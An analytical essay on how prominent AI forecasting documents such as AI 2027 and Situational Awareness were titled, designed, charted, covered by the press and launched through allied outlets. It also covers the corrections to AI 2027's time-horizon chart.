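Despite the note, newspapers misunderstood the new forecasting model that the project released on 31 December and reported it as a retreat. A *Guardian* story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". The Independent quoted his statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, but its headline was about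 a "doom timeline".

At the end of January the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in the articles. Several had compared the old modal year with new figures based on medians. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was labelled as using Lifland's more cautious assumptions by default. Comparing the 2027 in the title with the *Guardian*'s 2034 suggested a delay of about seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI, a slightly earlier milestone, had moved by two or three. The project accepted part of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's numbers first.

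Months earlier, a commenter had warned Kokotajlo that this would happen. The commenter argued that many people judge public figures by a fixed idea of what they believe, so when the authors' views finally seemed to change, they would appear to be altering the prediction to fit the evidence. The commenter suggested renaming the scenario loudly, perhaps to "If AI was 2027".

Kokotajlo shared the worry but disliked the idea of renaming *AI 2027*, which kept its name. He thought a new name would mean giving up a lot to draw attention to something the team had said from the beginning, though he added that "maybe we just need to suck it up and do it". He also thought it would be too difficult to rewrite a single scenario whenever the team changed its mind. He preferred to publish several big scenarios set in different years, including one called "AI 2032" for Lifland's median at the time.

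The damage to the authors' standing is hard to measure. They drew a lot of ridicule in the winter of 2025–26, mostly from people who had seen little beyond the title. But by July 2026 Axios was introducing them as the group whose first essay the vice president had read, without mentioning a failed prophecy. The project's own *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of real events at 70–90% of the scenario's, which made the ridicule look premature. Yudkowsky warned about what people will think once 2027 is over, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

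Naming a year also brought the scenario more publicity. The January articles appeared nine months after the launch, by which time most documents of this kind have been forgotten. They reported a delay to the forecast, which was possible only because the scenario had given a date.

### Whether to take the dates out

The same argument came up over *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time before publication. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project had paid to criticise drafts, advised the team to remove every date after the deal between the United States and China. He thought that the details were the valuable part, and that the pace of events after such a deal would depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in safety research and what citizens vote for.

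Ngo also worried about the title. In the story, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over control to them in 2040. With that year in the title, he expected many people to hear only that the authors recommend giving AIs power by 2040, much sooner than he or almost anyone else would want. He thought the title, like that of *AI 2027*, was chosen too much for its catchiness. The team kept the dates but asked him to publish his criticisms alongside the launch.

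The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, rejected the advice, as he had rejected similar complaints about *AI 2027*. He argued that a story like this can't be told properly without dates, and that if they had been left out, critics would first have complained that they were missing. He also dislikes what he calls "Isolated Demands For Anti-Virality", meaning requests that a document be less catchy in case somebody gets the wrong idea. He thinks people who stop at the headline were never going to read the rest, and that a date might even draw some of them in.

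Mowshowitz is probably right that most people will reduce any long document to a few words, however it is written. But he says Ngo proposed removing all the dates, when Ngo wanted to remove only the later ones. The story could have kept the 2029 date for its deal and numbered the stages after that. This would have addressed much of Mowshowitz's objection, though it would have required a different title.

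The first news report gave some support to both men. Axios wrote that the proposal "calls for delaying the development of superintelligence to 2040". In that sentence, Axios included the date, as Ngo had feared, but presented it as the end of a delay and did not mention the handover of power that worried him.

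## Interactive web pages and charts

*AI 2027* was published as a microsite, a small website built for a single document, with its own address and design. The site's builders believe the design accounts for a large share of the scenario's impact. They may be right, but nobody has tested this. A chart that the authors used to promote the scenario turned out to be wrong in several ways.

### What visitors to *AI 2027* see

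The story runs down the page in one long column. To its right, a dashboard of statistics changes as the reader scrolls. The AI Futures Project cited it in the launch post as one of the site's "cool features". The dashboard shows the date in the story, ratings of the leading AI's skill at tasks such as coding and hacking, and how many copies of that AI the fictional company OpenBrain is running. Even someone skimming can see how fast AI is advancing. By March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed.

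More charts appear within the text. One compares the computing power needed to train GPT-3 and GPT-4, two real OpenAI models, with that needed for the fictional Agent-1, which is 200 times GPT-4's. A set of "key metrics" for 2026 includes $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain and 2.5% of America's power capacity used by AI. Real and invented numbers appear in the same style, which makes the story look like a continuation of the historical record. The charts also carry the site's address, so people who see a screenshot of one can find the rest.

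The site puts most of its technical explanations in boxes that open when clicked. For example, in the spring of 2027, OpenBrain's AIs start thinking in "neuralese" instead of English. Most readers can accept this and read on, but those who open the box learn that each word fragment an AI writes for itself carries only about 17 bits of information, while its internal states consist of thousands of numbers. An AI that could pass those states back to itself might therefore convey over 1,000 times more information. Readers also learn why AI companies had apparently not done this yet.

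This arrangement suits both casual readers and specialists, but the boxes also contain some important caveats. Readers who don't open the one headed "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026" will miss the warning that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster than in the story.

When the story splits, the reader has to choose an ending to continue. The site colours the "race" ending red. Clicks on this choice would be a good measure of how many people got that far, but the project does not seem to have published the number.

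Five research supplements accompany the story. They cover when AI will match the best human coders, how fast progress will be after that, computing power, the goals AIs might develop, and security. The supplements were only partly the basis for the story. Daniel Kokotajlo later explained that the team had worked on both in parallel for months. The team put its computing forecasts directly into the story, but used the timelines forecast mostly to check that 2027 was plausible. By the team's estimate, the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and almost none of the people who reviewed late drafts looked at it.

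The scenario is also available as a PDF and an audio recording. These versions can't have a dashboard that follows the reader, and they have to present the two endings one after the other. *Understanding the Impact of Spatial Immersion in Web Data Stories* (2024) describes scroll-animated pages as an emerging standard on both phones and computers. But a phone screen has little room for a second column, so phone readers probably can't see the dashboard beside the text as laptop readers can.

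Kokotajlo posted only the first half of the story on LessWrong and urged people to read it on the website instead, because it was "much better" there and had the sliding dashboard. A user called Manuel copied this introduction to the Effective Altruism Forum, another discussion site where many people worry about AI. LessWrong readers who wanted to know how the story ended had to visit the website, whether or not the dashboard interested them.

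### The straight line in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's site for *Situational Awareness* is much simpler. Each chapter is an ordinary web page, and the whole series is also available as a PDF. Its best-known chart shows "effective compute", the computing power that goes into an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the amount by a fixed factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line runs from GPT-2 in 2019 through GPT-4 in 2023 and on towards 2028. Labels match levels of compute to levels of ability, from a preschooler to a smart high schooler and finally an automated AI researcher.

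Aschenbrenner wrote that expecting AGI by 2027 just requires "believing in straight lines on a graph". Readers can grasp this argument from the chart in a few seconds, with no animation. But the chart combines growth in computing power, which researchers can estimate reasonably well, with the judgement that a certain amount of computing power produces something like a smart high schooler. Someone who sees only the chart can't easily tell the estimate from the judgement.

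The essays and the two hits of February 2026 spread without a dashboard, so an interactive site is not necessary, though it could still help.

### What the builders claim

The AI Futures Project says that Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone designed and built the site, with help from Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer. In Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal, Habryka claimed about 30% of the credit for his team and gave the other 70% to the AI Futures Project and Scott Alexander. He argued that the design and branding had a huge effect on the scenario's reach, and that no other team could have done a comparably good job. His evidence is that many other teams have since asked Lightcone for similar websites. Their requests suggest that they admired the site or envied its traffic, but they had no better way than anyone else of knowing whether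 the design had caused that traffic.

If the scenario would have had 30% less impact without the site, the site increased its impact by about 43%. In the simple model of sharing described earlier, that could happen if each reader brought in an average of 0.65 new readers instead of 0.5, which a good design could plausibly achieve. But nobody could detect such a change from the total number of views alone.

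Habryka made a bolder claim about the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report by Simon Bazelon, Lauren Harper Pope and Liam Kerr on how to reform the Democratic Party. He guesses that the website increased the report's impact by 60–70%, and that Lightcone "naively" deserves about 35% of the credit. He thinks the report would otherwise have been published as an embedded PDF, which would have been very hard to read on a phone. Lightcone built the website within a week, working through about three nights, in time for publication on 27 October 2025. The report got millions of views on social media and coverage in most major American news outlets.

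The point about phones is persuasive, because readers often have to zoom in on a PDF and drag it around to follow each line. But much of the report's reach came through newspapers, and political journalists would probably have read it in any format. Many people who saw it on social media may never have opened the site. The American press was also already eager to cover the subject.

Habryka had an obvious reason to give his own team generous credit, because Lightcone needed about $2 million for the following year and he expected to shut it down if it raised less than $1.4 million. But he claimed only about 7% of the credit for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website Lightcone also worked on, and he openly disagreed with parts of *AI 2027*, including its timelines. His figures are still guesses, and no outsider has checked them.

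### Experiments on scroll-driven pages

Designers call this format, in which text and pictures change as the reader scrolls, "scrollytelling." Several experiments have compared it with plainer formats, but none has used anything like a 70-page scenario.

In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) gave 454 people a real company's privacy policy in one of five formats. The scrolling version kept the full text on the left and explained it with animations on the right, with a progress bar between the two. People who used it found the policy clearer, more engaging and less mentally demanding than people who read plain text did. But they understood about as much as people who used other formats, and people who used one version with a table understood slightly more.

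An earlier experiment found some benefit for memory. In *What Remains in Mind*, Schneiders (2020) turned a short video about the environmental effects of eating meat into a text, an audio recording and a scrolling page, then gave 381 internet users in Germany a surprise quiz. People who saw the video or the scrolling page remembered more than those who heard the audio, and in some comparisons more than those who read the text. However, people remembered the most from the text relative to the time they spent on it. The extra time is a disadvantage for busy readers, but authors who want their story to be remembered may be happy for people to spend longer on the page.

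Both studies are weak evidence about traffic. The participants had agreed to take part, while visitors to a website can leave whenever they like. Schneiders also excluded 55 people, in some cases because they had spent an unusually short time on the page. This was reasonable, since they may not have taken the survey seriously, but people who leave quickly are the ones a web designer hopes to keep. Neither study was designed to test whether people would send the page to a friend.

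*Understanding the Impact of Spatial Immersion* lists complaints about scrolling pages that take control of the reader's scrolling, and about animations with no obvious connection to what the reader is doing. *ScrollyVis* (2022) notes that poor design can easily annoy or distract people, and that scrolling pages take considerably longer to make than static articles. An average scrolling page may therefore not hold readers better than a static article, even if a well-made one does.

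It is also unclear how many readers stay long enough to benefit. SNPA's *Scrolling for story* cites Pew Research Center figures showing that people reading news on their phones spent an average of 123 seconds on articles of 1,000 words or more, compared with 57 seconds on shorter ones. This suggests that length doesn't put readers off immediately. But people can read only about 500 words in two minutes, and the dashboard in *AI 2027* has hardly begun to move by then.

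A better test would have been for Lightcone to show half of the site's visitors the dashboard and the other half a plain page, then compare how far each group read and how often they shared the link. Nobody has reported doing this for any of the scenario documents.

### The chart of AI task lengths

The biggest dispute about the presentation of *AI 2027* concerned one chart. It used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can do with a certain reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. *AI 2027* reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since.

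A box in the March 2027 section of AI 2027 plots the time horizons of past AIs along with a curve that bends sharply upwards. By March 2027, the curve reaches tasks that would take a human years. That is when OpenBrain's AI becomes a superhuman coder in the story, meaning it can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon is 15% easier than the last.

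The authors also shared versions of the chart on X and on Alexander's blog. When results for OpenAI's next models came out, the new points fell on the curve. Alexander wrote that this seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo was more careful, saying it was "way too early to call" but that the data seemed consistent with the scenario.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Most of it dealt with the forecasting model in the timelines supplement, but titotal also asked whether the authors had been "sending out a false graph". The table lists titotal's complaints about the chart and another mistake that the authors found themselves.

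| Problem | Explanation or correction |
|---|---|
| The latest AI on the chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 | The authors fixed this in later versions, but it was still on the website in June |
| The two earliest AIs, GPT-2 and GPT-3, were missing, which made the curve appear to fit better | The authors had considered their time horizons too short to mean much, but included them in a later version |
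| The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10% | The higher figure was a rough substitute for AI speeding up its own development, which the model calculated separately |
| The curve did not come from the model | The authors agreed, and added a real trajectory from the model in December 2025 |
| The code did not draw the curve that the caption described | The authors found this bug well after the critique |

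The difference between 10% and 15% matters more than it seems to. The model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all future doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months,

even though there are infinitely many of them. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after less than four years. With 15%, the sum is 4.5/0.15, or 30 months, so a small change in the caption brings the explosion forward by more than a year. The starting time horizon makes no difference to these dates. titotal pointed out that an AI which could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach infinity just as soon. The authors replied that anyone who assumes a much lower starting point should also assume slower doublings at first.

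More seriously, the curve did not come from the model at all. Eli Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a "rough sense" of the forecast. He then generated real runs of the model, kept only those that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the curve was not representative of them. He had planned from the start to use a real run but ran out of time before the launch.

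titotal argued that people would look at how well the curve fitted new data and treat this as evidence about the forecast. The critique also suggested that the combination of a compelling story and "seemingly-rigorous research" might have been the "secret sauce" that made *AI 2027* go viral. This too is a guess, but it fits with what one forum commenter reported. Most of the people the commenter had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story.

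### The authors' reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland apologised for the chart soon after the critique appeared and gave titotal $500 from their fund for people who found errors. At the end of the year, a much longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, announced the bug in the code. The authors had meant each doubling of the time horizon to get 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of its logarithm. Doubling a time horizon of 100 seconds gives 200 seconds, while doubling its logarithm gives 10,000 seconds. As a result, the curve rose too fast in 2025, at the edge of what was possible under the model, but was about right at the start of 2027.

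The authors also corrected the model itself. After they addressed problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, one version's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In a disclaimer added to the timelines supplement, they said it relied heavily on intuitive judgement.

They argued that the chart was less misleading than titotal thought. They pointed out that the caption described their intended method and did not attribute the curve to the model. They also argued that most people on X had never heard of the model and would have taken the curve to show roughly what happens in the story, as the authors intended.

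They also argued that the mistake had worked against them. The real model predicted slower progress in 2025 than the curve did, so AIs that landed on the curve were ahead of the model's forecast. With a correct chart, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence that powerful AI was coming soon.

This is correct as far as the evidence goes, but it leaves out how people react to charts. People see a point exactly on a line as a successful prediction and a point well above it as a miss, even if the higher point suggests that the forecasters were too cautious. The wrong chart may therefore have been better publicity than the right one. The authors don't seem to have intended this, and they admit they had not thought much about it at the time.

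In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal's work and joked that the way to get such thoughtful criticism is to post the wrong answer, at length, on the internet. The AI 2027 team deserves some credit for publishing its code, which let titotal confirm that it contained no trace of the curve. The discrepancy would have been much harder to catch if the team had shared only the picture.

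### Why the picture has to be right by itself

The website put the chart in an expandable box with an explanation, but on X it appeared as a picture with a sentence or two above it. Readers there could not open the box and had no particular reason to suspect that the curve and the model were different things.

The title of *AI 2027* caused similar trouble, but a chart can mislead people more than a title can. Most people know that a title simplifies, but when they see a curve running through real measurements, they will reasonably assume that somebody calculated it.

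Corrections also reach fewer people than the original, partly because screenshots on social media still show the old version. The revised chart appeared on the site in December 2025, eight months after the launch, when the site had probably already received most of its 9 million views that year.

Authors who hope people will share a chart therefore need to put the essential information in the image. This chart could have had the label "illustration, not model output" beside the curve. Better still, it could have shown a range of model runs, like the graph Lifland made for titotal. A range would have been less striking than a single curve, and perhaps fewer people would have shared it, but those who did would have passed on the uncertainty too.

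### Imitators

Other groups now want websites like this one, and some have approached Lightcone directly. In 2026, startup founders could also apply to Manifund and Lightcone's *Surplus*, a 12-week incubator in Berkeley, California, that invests $100,000 in each startup. The projects it wants to fund include "Microsites like AI 2027", made with thoughtful design and "an eye for virality". Because Lightcone built the original, this is better evidence that Lightcone has confidence in the format than that the format works.

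The organisers argue that AI has made software easy to write, but that AI models still fail at visual design, product taste and distribution. If so, a site as polished as *AI 2027*'s will remain hard to make. Such sites may also become less effective as more of them appear. In April 2025 an AI forecast with its own dashboard was a novelty, and some people may have shared it for that reason alone.

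## Authors, allied outlets and same-day launches

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both reached many people on the day they came out. Each launched with a long interview on the same podcast, and *AI 2027* also had a column in the *New York Times*. The authors got this coverage partly because they knew the people who ran the outlets, and partly because their own careers made a good story.

### How an exclusive works

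An exclusive is an agreement that lets one outlet see or report on a document before the others. Typically, the authors send a draft, answer questions and set an embargo, a time before which the outlet may not publish. This gives the outlet a story its rivals don't have, and time to read the document properly and find critics. The authors get a finished article on launch day, written by someone who has probably read more than the summary.

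Giving one outlet early access also carries risks for the authors. Outlets that were left out may ignore the document, and the chosen one can still cover it unfavorably. The authors can instead give several outlets early access under the same embargo. Each outlet gets less of an advantage, but all the coverage appears at once. This may help a document spread, because people often need to come across something more than once before they act on it. A reader who sees the same title in a newspaper and on a podcast in one day may look it up.

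*AI 2027* seems to have been shared with several outlets before launch. A *Times* columnist, a podcaster and several bloggers all knew about it before the public did, and there is no sign that any of them had been promised an exclusive. The clearest exclusive for any of the five documents was Axios's first look at *AI 2040*, more than a year later.

### *Situational Awareness*, 4 June 2024

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays, and Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is popular with people who work in AI, released an interview with him about them. Aschenbrenner's blog post *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* gives the interview's length as four and a half hours. That is about an hour longer than it would take to read the essays.

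The post includes Patel's same-day announcement on X, which lists topics from the conversation, such as the trillion-dollar computing cluster, Chinese espionage at AI labs, and "leaving OpenAI and starting an AGI investment firm". The launch therefore publicised the author's dispute with his former employer and his new business as well as the essays.

Listeners to Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* heard about Aschenbrenner's investment firm before his essays. Patel introduces him as a friend who graduated top of his class at Columbia University at 19 and worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Patel then announces the firm and names four of its backers: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. All of this takes less than 40 seconds. Patel mentions the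 essays only after Aschenbrenner has thanked him for the invitation.

Patel and Aschenbrenner probably recorded the interview before launch day, although Patel says in it that Aschenbrenner is releasing the series "today". A minute later Aschenbrenner says Nvidia's first blockbuster earnings call happened "exactly a year ago today", and that call took place on 24 May 2023. If he was being precise, they recorded the interview about 11 days before the launch. That would have left time to edit the video, prepare a transcript and divide the conversation into 14 titled chapters, so that people could pick one instead of watching all four and a half hours.

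Patel was far from neutral. He told listeners that he had learned much of what he knew about AI from three people, and that Aschenbrenner was probably the most important of them. They and a few others met for dinner before Patel's interviews to work out what he should ask. Patel had already raised one of Aschenbrenner's arguments from this episode in a question to an earlier guest, John Schulman of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner said he had discovered the podcast when its best episode had a couple of hundred views.

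This friendship helped both men. Patel could question someone whose ideas he knew well, and said he wanted to get "all the stuff on the record now". Aschenbrenner got hours to make his case to an audience already interested in AI. The episode was much closer to a book launch than to an investigation, though Patel did push back, for example by asking who could possibly build a ten-gigawatt data centre.

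The conversation also gave people reasons to listen that had little to do with the essays' argument. About 15 minutes of it cover what happened at OpenAI, which said it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking internal information. He told Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. According to Fortune, he thought the real reason for his firing was a memo in which he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

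Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI gave him a story to offer a podcast, which an outsider who wrote the same essays would not have had. It also gave the essays some authority. He wrote that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming, and his old job made it plausible that he was one of them. A longtime expert on AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". If so, his position mattered more than the originality of his ideas, because he could tell outsiders what insiders believed.

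### The essays and the fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, has the same name as the essays. It buys shares in companies likely to benefit from AI, such as chipmakers and power companies, and bets against industries that might fall behind. The last hour of the interview includes an 11-minute chapter on the fund. Aschenbrenner said in the interview that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI arrives, and that "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x."

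Critics concluded that the essays were a sales pitch. Some AI safety researchers told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had repurposed their arguments for caution and regulation to attract investors. One former OpenAI governance researcher said some people who worry about human extinction "basically think he sold out". Another former OpenAI researcher said many people agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapprove of raising money from hype about AGI, "even if the hype is justified".

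Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, sees the fund as a "theory of change", meaning a plan for influencing the world. Douglas says the fund gives Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance, and sums up the message as "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is". A spokesperson for the fund said Aschenbrenner has almost all of his net worth in it.

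This is a good answer to the suspicion that he doesn't believe his own forecast, but it doesn't address the complaint that the essays brought him clients. A fund manager can be sincere and still earn fees on other people's money, and the evidence suggests that the essays helped. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put his own money into the fund and now advises it, told Fortune that he found the paper "provocative".

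But the essays can't have won over the first backers, who already knew Aschenbrenner and had agreed to invest before the launch. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing the whole launch while still at OpenAI, because the fund came only two months after his dismissal. Fortune found no proof, though one former employee remembered him previewing themes from the essays in a talk at a company meeting.

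The fund may also have helped the essays spread. Professional investors see many predictions about technology, and one backed by Stripe's founders is harder to ignore. The fund's 47% gain after fees in the first half of 2025 then gave people a new reason to read a year-old document. *Situational Awareness* has no public audience figures, so it is impossible to say how many readers the fund added. The essays might have reached officials in Washington just as well without it, because those officials were concerned with the argument about competition with China.

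### *AI 2027*, 3 April 2025

The AI Futures Project began preparing its launch months in advance. In October 2024 Scott Alexander started volunteering part-time, "doing some writing and publicity work", as he put it in Astral Codex Ten. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), the authors got feedback on drafts from dozens of experts in AI policy and about a dozen people at leading AI companies.

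Some of these early readers had their own audiences. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the website before it went public and had played the team's role-playing game, as had Liv Boeree, who hosts the podcast *Win-Win*. Mowshowitz had also ranked the project as his top charity while advising a grantmaking fund. After the launch, he wrote two long posts about the scenario, and Boeree interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo.

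In the last week of March, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland invited Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, to their office in Berkeley. Kokotajlo drew the scenario's stages for Roose on a whiteboard, from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The photograph of Kokotajlo and Lifland that ran with Roose's column is dated 27 March, a week before the launch. Before the column appeared, Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, reviewed the scenario and gave Roose his opinion.

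Most of the launch coverage appeared on Thursday 3 April:

- The AI Futures Project opened the website.
- Patel released an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, which the episode listing *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives as three hours and four minutes long.
- The *Times* published Roose's column. The references in *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, confirm the date.
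- Alexander introduced the scenario to the readers of his blog.
- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that co-author Thomas Larsen used to run, urged everyone "from policymakers to the general public" to absorb it.

Public records don't show what time each of these appeared. But recording and editing a three-hour interview, or visiting an office and finding a critic for a column, takes longer than a morning, so the team must have agreed on the date with at least some of these people beforehand.

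The column reached more readers because other newspapers paid to reprint it. The Star in Malaysia published it on 4 April as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The *Financial Express* in India ran it the next day as Roose's *A Leading AI Lab Predicts the Forthcoming Gloom* (2025). That headline mislabelled the forecast's source, a nonprofit in a shared office building, as a leading AI lab.

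Roose had early access to the forecast but did not endorse it. He wrote that some of the group's views were extreme, and pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members have been warning about AI for years. He quoted Farhadi as saying that the forecast was not "grounded in scientific evidence". He also doubted that AIs with superhuman coding ability would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. But he agreed that powerful AI was coming soon and thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing.

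This was probably as good for publicity as praise. Most *Times* readers had never heard of the AI Futures Project, and the column gave them a dramatic summary of the plot, the name of the document and a reason to take its lead author seriously. The quotation from a critic, around the fifteenth paragraph, was a small drawback by comparison.

The outlets described the forecast differently. In Roose's column, Kokotajlo predicts AIs that are "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Alexander's post noted that the team's medians were later. Alexander's smaller, better-informed audience therefore learned about the uncertainty, while the newspaper's readers mostly got the date. This worsened the later confusion over the title, though the journalist was not to blame because the words were Kokotajlo's.

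### What the authors' names were worth

Kokotajlo had two credentials that journalists could explain in a sentence each. One was "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Alexander wrote in his launch post that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022, and the wave of AI-written propaganda he predicted did not arrive. Roose wrote more soberly that a number of the predictions had "proved prescient".

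Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave people a reason to read AI 2027 and introduced him better than a job title would have. Thousands of people have opinions about when AGI will arrive, and a reporter needs some way to choose between them. The earlier forecast was still useful to him a year after the launch, when Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) checked how its predictions had turned out. One good forecast is limited evidence that the next will be right, particularly as AI 2027 covered events much less like anything that had happened before.

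The way Kokotajlo left OpenAI also gave him credibility. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast, says this put millions of dollars in equity at risk. The *Times* and other outlets covered the dispute, and in 2024 Kokotajlo told Roose that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Roose had therefore already interviewed him and was following the subject when he came to Berkeley in March 2025.

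The refusal also made it hard to accuse Kokotajlo of exaggerating for money, a charge often made against Aschenbrenner, because he had just put most of his family's wealth at risk in order to speak. The AI Futures Project did have some financial interests, however. It accepts donations, and attention helps it raise them. Alexander also wrote in his launch post that Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, worked for an investment firm that had bought an early stake in Anthropic. Alexander presented this as proof of good forecasting. A critic could have argued that it was a reason to want people to believe in rapid progress, though Vollmer was not one of the five authors and the scenario does little to promote AI companies.

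The other authors had credentials that mattered more to specialists. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting tournament run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Romeo Dean had led an AI safety group for Harvard students.

Alexander contributed the audience of his blogs, *Slate Star Codex* and its successor *Astral Codex Ten*, which have had a large and devoted following for over a decade. Many of his readers work in technology. He also rewrote drafts that the others had produced, but said he couldn't take credit for the forecast "or even for the lion's share of the writing and publicity". Roose's column could give the impression that Alexander wrote the scenario, because Roose wrote that the team "brought in a writer" to help turn the forecast into a story and quoted Lifland as saying, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging".

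Alexander rarely goes on podcasts, but he agreed to appear on Patel's because, he wrote, "I'm hoping that my celebrity will get people to pay attention". He compared himself to a Hollywood actor brought along to discuss a famine with an aid expert. The plan seems to have made sense. According to the chapter times on Patel's episode page, the final chapter is nearly half an hour of Alexander's advice on blogging. That gave fans of his who didn't care about AI forecasts a reason to listen, and they would have heard Kokotajlo's argument before reaching it.

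Patel also lent the scenario his own credibility. He wrote in his show notes that he had come in sceptical, had learned a lot by raising his objections, and "highly" recommended the document. Much of the interview is about those objections, especially whether some bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion. Listeners who trusted Patel could hear him raise their own doubts and hear them answered, which is more persuasive than a press release.

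Almost everyone who promoted the scenario on 3 April was one of its authors, or a friend or former colleague of theirs. Roose was the main exception. This fits Liu-Thompkins's finding that people with strong ties to a video's creator make the best first sharers, although her study didn't cover newspapers or essays. The reliance on close ties would also make the launch hard to copy, because another group could buy a handsome website but not a 2021 forecast that came true or a famous blogger who had spent six months on the project.

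### How many visitors the interview can explain

The AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors in the first few weeks and said that 166,000 people had watched the interview with Patel. Even if all those viewers had then opened the scenario, they would have been only about a sixth of the visitors.

This understates the podcast's part in some ways. "Watched" presumably refers to the video, so it leaves out people who listened on Spotify or Apple Podcasts or read the transcript. Viewers may also have told other people, who then visited the site without seeing the interview. But some of the 166,000 must have stopped after a few minutes, and many had probably found the scenario first and then looked for the interview.

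If the interview had supplied all the first readers, with S at 166,000, the formula S/(1 − R) requires an R of about 0.83 to reach a million. Every 100 readers would have had to bring in 83 more, which is close to the best result among the campaigns that Watts and his colleagues measured. If all the launch outlets together sent half a million people, an R of 0.5 would have been enough. The second case seems more likely because the *Times*, Alexander's blog and several forums were all sending readers at the same time, but nobody outside the project can check.

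The project could settle much of this by publishing where its visitors came from. Website owners can usually see which link a visitor clicked, so the team may know how many people arrived from the *Times*, X or Alexander's blog. These figures would be far better evidence than the totals, although someone who heard a title on a podcast and then searched for it would be counted as coming from the search engine.

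### The weeks after the launch

Most documents of this kind get one day of attention, but Kokotajlo kept giving interviews about *AI 2027* for weeks, to outlets with very different audiences. He appeared in five of the six interviews in the project's tally. He returned to *Hard Fork*, the *Times* technology podcast that Roose hosts with Newton, for the episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*. He also talked to Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster whose listeners probably don't overlap much with Patel's. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists, and OpenAI, which Kokotajlo had left a year before.

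Some of these invitations came because the scenario was already famous and controversial. The host of the podcast of Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, told listeners that some people had praised the scenario and others were skeptical of its leaps, but that few could deny it had "struck a nerve". He said this was why he was glad to have Kokotajlo and Lifland on. Each of these appearances then brought the scenario to people who had missed the controversy.

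Many sceptics also took up the team's invitation to bet against the forecast. By the time of the tally the team had confirmed two bets, both with named judges:

| Sceptic | What the sceptic is betting | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Basch | AI will not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028 | $100 on each side |
| Jan Kulveit | *AI 2027* will turn out less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like", judged as of April 2028 | Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins |

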